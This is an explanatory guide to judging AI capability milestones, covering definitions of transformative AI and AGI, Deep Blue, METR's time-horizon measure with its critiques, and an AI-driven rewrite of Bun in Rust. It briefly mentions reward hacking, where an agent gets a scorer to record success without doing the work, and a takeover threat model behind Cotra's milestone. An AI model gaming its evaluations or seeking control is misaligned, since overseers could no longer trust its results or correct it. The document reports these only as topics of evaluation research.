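# How to judge whether AI capability milestones are transformative

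## What "transformative" means and what to ask of a milestone

A capability milestone is a stated task or level of performance that an AI system has reportedly reached or that someone forecasts it will reach. Examples include beating the world chess champion, finishing a software job that takes a person several days, folding laundry in an unfamiliar house, and proving a famous conjecture. People call a milestone transformative when they believe it changes society or the economy on a large scale, or shows that such a change is close. They often disagree, partly because they mean different things by the milestone itself and by the word "transformative".

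The claim "AI can now do X" can mean several different things. If X is preparing a company's tax return, a system may have done it once, perhaps on the fortieth attempt, with an accountant picking out the attempt that worked. Researchers will care because they now know it is possible, but accountants can ignore it. Or the system may usually succeed. An accountant can then use it, but somebody still has to check every return because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. If the system is also cheap, companies that never paid for advice may start using it, and fees come under pressure. Finally, the system may replace the accountant, so that returns go to the tax office without an accountant looking at them. At that point, jobs and legal liability are at stake. A single success is weak evidence that a system can replace anybody.

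### Definitions by effect

The most demanding definition in common use comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In his view, both revolutions changed civilization fundamentally and permanently.

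Karnofsky thought this definition left a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is that a technology consisting mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.

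The wording about jobs specifies a fixed year, so the target doesn't change as people stop doing the work that machines take over. It also limits cost, so a system that could do a lawyer's work at ten times a lawyer's pay would not count.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this definition requires. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across it misunderstood it, perhaps because the much-discussed "fourth industrial revolution" usually means something far smaller. To show how large a change he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

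Whether AI brings about a transition depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI, and better wording would not change that. Suppose that today's systems, with no further progress, would take twenty years to remake the economy, and that next year's would take two. Both would eventually do so, and it is unclear which should be called transformative. Someone who thinks existing systems would eventually be enough can correctly say, under the short definition, that transformative AI is already here.

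Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the concept into levels. They took the common feature of technological transformations to be practical irreversibility, meaning that no group, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced, could undo the change. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely cost lives on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons also meet it because they permanently changed how great powers think about war. Irreversibility alone is a low bar, since even the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is almost impossible to replace. So they added two dimensions that vary from case to case: breadth, meaning how many parts of life a change reaches, and extremity, meaning how large it is for its time.

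| Level | What changes | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change "broad enough to impact most important aspects of life and society"; a general rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
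| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, with effects extreme enough to change measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The middle level is comparable to what economists call general-purpose technologies. These start with much room for improvement, come into use across most of the economy, and prompt inventions in other fields. Economists usually count the steam engine and the computer among them, but not nuclear weapons, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a separate category for technologies that drastically change one important thing.

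"Transformative AI", without an adverb, names the middle level in this scheme but the top level in Karnofsky's. A person who predicts that AI will be transformative may mean a change on the scale of electricity or of the industrial revolution, and the second prediction needs far more evidence. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a survey of the evidence by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found usage ranging from the reorganization of a few industries to Karnofsky's comparison. It settled on Allan Dafoe's 2018 phrase, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". The stronger definitions all involve broad and lasting change in society, and the strongest involves change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

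Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could become narrowly transformative without further technical advances if governments used surveillance technology that already existed much more widely. No capability milestone would mark that change. The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to broader change, and a sudden advance could have radical effects without milder ones first as a warning. Anyone who waits for productivity to rise before taking radical change seriously is assuming an order that may not hold.

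### Definitions by capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to what it does to the world, according to LessWrong's *Transformative AI*. The best-known definition of AGI is in the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

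This definition is close to Karnofsky's wording about jobs but leaves out the price. It is also vague, since "most" could refer to tasks, jobs or dollars, "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one, and physical work may or may not count. More important, a system might meet the definition but go unused because it costs too much to run. AI might also transform society while falling well short of the definition, and OpenAI itself expects "broad societal impact before AGI". In Karnofsky's example, systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and still be worse than people at many other things.

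The definition of AGI had one hard test, when billions of dollars came to depend on it. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the contract counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This replaced a test of capability with a measurable financial effect. In October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, from April 2026, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

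People still use the term loosely in public. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. It adds that no empirical test is generally accepted, though many have been proposed, including the ten tasks in a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

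In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser attributes part of the confusion to people treating generality and level of performance as the same thing. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with those models because they were general. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, doesn't apply it to today's systems because they need the entire internet to learn what they know. The two could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, and neither answer would help an employer or a minister decide what to expect.

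### A self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting the risks of advanced AI, tries to avoid the term "AGI". In January 2026, she responded in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine profitably, but she did not find the argument very interesting because it is so easy to weaken the definition of "AGI". She proposed another milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

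This milestone is appealing because one can list what it would take. Robots would have to repair the power grid and the data centers. To grow, the AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and build new power stations. Later they would need to find substitutes for whatever ran short. Cotra thought it clear that no existing system could do this, but that such an AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. She suspected that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, and she counted this in the milestone's favor because it exposes a real disagreement.

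The milestone requires AI to be deployed as well as capable. If AI could run a power station but people still ran it, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this requirement a strength. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. The forecast depends heavily on that estimate, which is her judgment on a question she calls an open research problem.

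Cotra acknowledges some of what her milestone leaves out. AI systems might take control of the world while they still relied on people for physical work. There would also probably be an ambiguous period, with robots everywhere and AI doing most of the research, when nobody could tell whether the few remaining human workers were dispensable. Cotra chose the milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would stop working too. Its larger limitation is that it comes too late for judging social change. If AI did the work behind half of the world's 2016 wages while human crews still repaired the power lines, it would meet Karnofsky's test but not Cotra's. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms, similarly finds that the suitable definition depends on whether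 a person wants to build the technology, study its effects or regulate it.

### What makes a milestone well specified

Whatever the purpose of a milestone, people need to be able to agree afterwards on whether a system has reached it, so the wording should be clear and easy to evaluate. The milestone should have some connection to an important event, such as AI gaining an ability it has so far lacked or affecting the economy. It should measure the thing of interest directly and not through a proxy, and a system should not be able to satisfy the wording by a trick or a fluke.

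Proxies appeal because they work well on people, but they can mislead when applied to AI. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually learn to practice law. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could pass it by drawing on an enormous body of training text, but it lacked the memory, extended reasoning and factual reliability that a lawyer needs with a real client. Exam questions are short and self-contained, which makes them easy to mark but also lets a system answer them without being able to do the job.

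Proxies can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to LawAI, computers improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

Some milestones allow degenerate solutions. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories and aphorisms by a program called Racter, would have met the milestone "a publisher brings out a book by a computer" in 1984, though any interest it drew came from the novelty of its author. Any milestone defined as doing something for the first time has this weakness. "Contributes to open-source software" is no better, since a program could meet it by correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. A more reliable version would have an AI attempt a random sample of open requests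 from many software projects and measure the share of its solutions that the maintainers accept. A percentage also records progress along the way, rather than only the moment a milestone is passed.

Even that version has a flaw shared by every milestone that uses real work. Once AI can handle a certain kind of request, people stop leaving such requests open. The requests that remain are therefore the ones AI cannot handle, so the score may not rise even as AI's ability does.

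### Eight questions

A well-specified milestone lets us say what happened, and the definitions of transformative AI help us judge how much it matters. Together they lead to eight questions to ask about any case. The list combines the ideas above, and none of the works named here presents it in this form.

1. What exactly did the system do, and which system was it? In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra's part was to formalize and verify it. As AGI Society notes, what several systems achieve between them is not evidence of what any one of them can do.
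2. How reliably does it succeed, over a fair sample of attempts and under which conditions? Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard testing software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.
3. How much human help did it have? Help can come beforehand, when experts prepare the system for the task, or during the work, or afterwards, when somebody discards the failures.
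4. Does the success transfer to places, objects or tasks that the system was not trained on?
5. What does it cost and how long does it take, compared with a person?
6. Does anyone use it regularly for real work, or has it only appeared in tests and demonstrations?
7. How much of the economy does it touch? Karnofsky's half of all wages is one end of the scale. Economic growth is the obvious measure, though it can lag years behind the technology.
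8. Does it speed up further progress, in science generally or in AI itself?

The answers do not add up to a score. Centre for Future Generations argues that one should judge AI's potential by what it does best, not what it does worst, because people can choose to use it only where it is strong. AI that predicts how proteins fold is valuable even if chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry". This argument is persuasive when people can separate a task from the work around it. But most jobs combine many tasks, and whether a person is still needed depends on the task AI does worst. A strong answer to the last question can outweigh poor answers elsewhere. For example, a system with no customers could soon lead to systems with many if it made AI research much faster.

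### An example: chess in 1997

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. According to the American Physical Society, this was the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. It is therefore clear what the machine did. The result was also a surprise, since expert commentators had unanimously predicted an easy win for Kasparov, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

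Deep Blue's reliability is hard to judge. It beat Kasparov by one point over six games, and in the last game Kasparov made a disastrous early mistake and resigned after 19 moves. IBM retired the machine after the match, so nobody could gather more evidence.

Deep Blue had a great deal of human help beforehand. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, played test games against it, and the engineers corrected the gaps he found in its knowledge of chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), three of its builders, attribute the win to several things, including a chess search engine on a single chip, a complex function for evaluating positions and a database of grandmasters' games.

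Hardly any of this was useful outside chess. In their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, the designers said they aimed to build every evaluation term from the chess books into the chip. The machine had 480 of these chips, 16 in each of the 30 nodes of a supercomputer, and examined about 200 million positions a second. It was fast enough to play a champion at tournament pace, but only on equipment that few organizations could have afforded, and its chess skill was built into that hardware.

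IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, says the chess computer's architecture was widely used in financial modeling. If so, engineers had to adapt its method of spreading a huge calculation across many processors. The machine never went into regular use, and its two racks are now in two museums, according to the Chess.com page *Deep Blue (Chess Computer)*. IBM later built other large computers, including Blue Gene and Watson, but Deep Blue could not help design them.

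On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov does not reach even the narrow level, unless chess counts as a sector of society. People had cared about computer chess because it seemed a good proxy for thinking, but very fast search with good rules for rating positions could win without any general ability to reason. Some researchers had doubts from the start. The papers from AAAI's workshop that year, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, include "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

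## Software tasks that take a person days: the METR time horizon

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do software work is the time horizon from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR gives AI agents more than two hundred tasks and compares their record with the time skilled people needed for the same work. An agent is an AI model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

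A length of time is easier to interpret than a test score. A score of 62% on a benchmark means little to someone who doesn't know the questions, but most people have some idea of what an engineer can do in five hours. Benchmarks also stop separating the best systems once they all score close to 100%, a problem researchers call saturation. Measuring in time also turns a vague milestone, "AI can do days of a programmer's work", into a claim that people can check.

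### From tasks to a curve

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Short tasks require little more than looking up a fact, while longer ones require writing a working function or training a classifier. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

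METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at UC Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR usually collects about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

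METR next builds an agent by connecting the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. It adjusts this setup on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but with restarts and checks an evaluation takes at least a week or two.

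Each run ends in success or failure. To summarize them, METR fits a logistic curve, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p is the agent's chance of success on tasks of that length, and h is the 50% time horizon. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, the slope, so an agent with a large β goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a narrow range of task lengths. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

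### A worked example

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 31 minutes to 161 minutes takes 2.38 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 / 2.38, or about 0.58 per doubling.

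An eight-hour task is 1.58 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The log-odds are then −0.58 × 1.58, or about −0.92, which corresponds to a 29% chance of success. The same calculation gives the chance at other lengths:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 31 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 2 hours 41 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
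| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon under three hours will sometimes finish a full day's task, so a single impressive success is weak evidence of its horizon. It will also fail at about three in ten tasks that take a person an hour. Extrapolating the curve suggests that it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

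The 29% estimate is quite uncertain. In January 2026 METR listed the same model at 173 minutes, with an interval from 81 to 411. With the slope held at 0.58, that interval alone allows a success rate from 18% to 47% on an eight-hour task. The 80% figure also adds less information than it seems to. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limitations that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent improves on very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

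Repeated attempts also help much less than an agent's success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 29% chance of success would succeed at least once in five tries 82% of the time. But on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The success rate mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and a manager cannot always know that beforehand.

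### From one hour to a working week

METR introduced the measure in a paper in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, had a horizon of just under an hour.

By the end of that year the models were outgrowing the tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, which it presented in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched to testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, which had a comparatively small effect. Most of the changes in the estimates came from the tasks and from chance:

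| Model | 50% horizon, old suite (95% interval) | 50% horizon, new suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |

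GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% without any change to the model. Estimates for older models fell while those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which it considers a natural result of updating the collection without rigid selection rules.

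The starting date has an even larger effect. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023, which means the horizon grows by a factor of about 7 a year. For models since 2024 it is only 89 days, or a factor of about 17 a year. For models since 2019 it is 196 days, or a factor of about 3.6 a year, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the period it covers.

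The new suite was soon nearly saturated too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she said she did not take the number literally, since METR had few very long tasks and had often only guessed how long they took people. At the top of the range, a few results determine where the curve crosses 50%.

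Choices about how to analyze the data, which once made little difference, also began to matter. In a research note that March, METR (2026) reported that correcting an error in its curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite therefore could not settle claims about tasks that take a person more than two eight-hour working days.

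METR published a new task suite on November 20, 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended. The report's title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

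The two figures are consistent with earlier results. Forty hours is about 43 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. That is a little over five doublings in the 19 months between that model and Astra, or one every three and a half months. But the figures don't show that progress has sped up this year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 days and the 89 days that METR reported in January for different starting dates. The doubling time in the March 2025 paper was seven months, and the "original" rate of four months that some news reports compared with the new rate came from later data.

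"About a working week" is also a rougher measurement than "about an hour" was. METR timed engineers on hour-long tasks, but timing week-long tasks is expensive because each attempt costs a week of an expert's pay and some attempts fail. Even in the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The claim that AI can do work that takes a person days therefore depends on experts' guesses about how long that work takes. If those guesses were twice the true length, the horizon would be half as long, about two and a half working days, which is still beyond the range of the old suite.

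### Tasks that call for judgment

Every result so far comes from tasks that a program can score. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check an answer in seconds, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses what to study next. METR's original suite tested agents on the kind of work that best suits their training. The central question about the chart is how far the gains carry over to other work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

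METR's November update included some tasks whose answers no program could check. One asked models to design new evaluations of AI that METR's own researchers could use, and the researchers scored the proposals. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments.

The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the design task, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Faisal reports the same result but adds that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". If both accounts are right, the bar is lower than METR's standard for work it would use.

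The people marking the design task are also potential customers for the work, which is an advantage over the rest of the suite. They know what a good evaluation looks like and have a reason to want one, so their verdict is close to an employer's. But the evidence is limited, because METR had few judgment tasks, a small group of colleagues marked the designs, and verbal ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is progress, but it gives little indication of when a model will produce something METR wants. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, welcomed the more open-ended evaluations and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

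The weakness matters especially for AI research, because METR chose these tasks to test skills needed to automate that research. An agent that can carry out a week-long experiment but cannot judge which experiments are worth that much time still depends on a person for direction. METR's separate study of research at Anthropic, published earlier that month, examines how much such an agent can speed up the work despite this limitation.

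### What a time horizon does not mean

The week in "a time horizon of a week" is how long the task takes a person. METR lists reading it as the time an agent can work by itself among the misunderstandings of its chart. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less. Running an agent for a week also doesn't demonstrate a week-long horizon, because the agent may have spent that time on something a person could do in an afternoon.

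Completing many short tasks does not add up to a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. A long task in METR's sense has parts that depend on one another. For example, when an engineer debugs a complicated system, each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier problems can understand.

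METR bases its task times on skilled people who are new to the task. They are more like a freelancer on the first day of a contract than an employee who knows the code, the customers and the reasons behind old decisions. Someone with that background might finish the same task much sooner, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long such work takes in practice. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

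The software time horizon is also weak evidence of when AI will be able to do other jobs, such as accounting or nursing. METR studied horizons in several fields and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Across all economically valuable work, it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the same agent might manage tasks that take a person days in one occupation but only minutes in another. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score, so most of the economy remains unmeasured.

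Finally, the chart does not cover every model. METR has limited capacity, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### The objection from messy work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026) points out that agents seldom succeed on the messier tasks in METR's own data. METR had looked for this problem in its March 2025 paper, where it rated its tasks for messiness on 16 factors that it expected to distinguish real work from test questions and affect agents' performance. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that their performance also dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

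METR and its critics therefore agree that the horizon overstates what agents can do in ordinary work, but they disagree about what this means for the trend. METR found similar, though noisier, growth on various subsets of its tasks. If messiness shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and each milestone arrives later. In its March 2025 paper, METR calculated that a tenfold error in the horizon would change a milestone's arrival date by only about two years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about one year.

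This reply works only if the factor stays constant, and it may be growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real horizons are far shorter than METR-based estimates and that the gap is widening.

METR's defenders also point out that it found similar growth in time horizons in other fields. A commenter on the AI news site Transformer, apparently Witkin, replies that these benchmarks share the faults of METR's own. According to the comment, annotators often guessed how long the tasks would take people, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models specifically to do well on them. This is a good reason not to count each field as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that horizons grow slowly on messy work. Showing that would require measuring performance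 on such work repeatedly over several years.

The method may not work in some fields, because it requires that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and difficulty for AI on video-understanding tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. In such cases, an agent may fail at five-minute tasks and succeed at five-hour ones, so a single time horizon is a poor summary of what it can do.

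### Is human time the right scale?

The time a software task takes a person predicts AI success well overall. But METR's formula assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, and in a second version they also estimated how hard each task was for AI, using methods psychologists developed for scoring exams.

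Tasks that take a person about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps look the same on METR's chart.

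To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out. Both versions of their curves did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same. The correction therefore affects the earlier part of the trend more than claims about the latest agents, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

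Their second version assigns each model a general ability score without using minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how capable the models are at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

Their main concern is that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than a day. If there is another flat stretch, say between two days and two weeks, a small gain in ability would get a model past it, and the horizon would rise sharply. If the curve becomes steeper, the horizon could stall while models continued to improve. METR's usual fit would not reveal either case. When they wrote, in October 2026, the longest tasks took people about 30 hours. The suite METR published the next month extends into the range they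 warned about.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from three or four people, or from an estimate. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by 14%. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of one week could then be about two days or more than two weeks. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the times of people who finished, and those who gave up would presumably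 have needed longer, so difficult tasks take longer than METR's averages. METR acknowledges a bias in the opposite direction, which arises because newcomers need more time than people who know the project.

If all the human times are 2.3 times too short, every model's horizon is too short by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would change it. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. But an employer deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job needs to know the length of the horizon, which is less certain than its growth rate.

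A stable doubling time also describes only the models that METR has already tested. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the January data. All four fit about equally well but diverged sharply when extended into the future. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity by a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that eventually levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential.

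## Whole programs and an employee's work

In 2026 several companies asked AI agents to rebuild entire programs that customers were already using. These jobs were much larger than most of those in METR's suite. Two of the projects are well documented, and in both the new code went into regular use.

### Two rewrites

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust over 11 days in May 2026. Sumner had set aside a week to try the idea and did not expect it to work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had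 bought Bun the previous December, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Before Claude wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the project were undoing each other's work, so he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults, seeing only the change and not the writer's reasoning. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output. When he found a problem, he changed the process that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

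Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still failed. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, after confirming that none had been skipped. Bun puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

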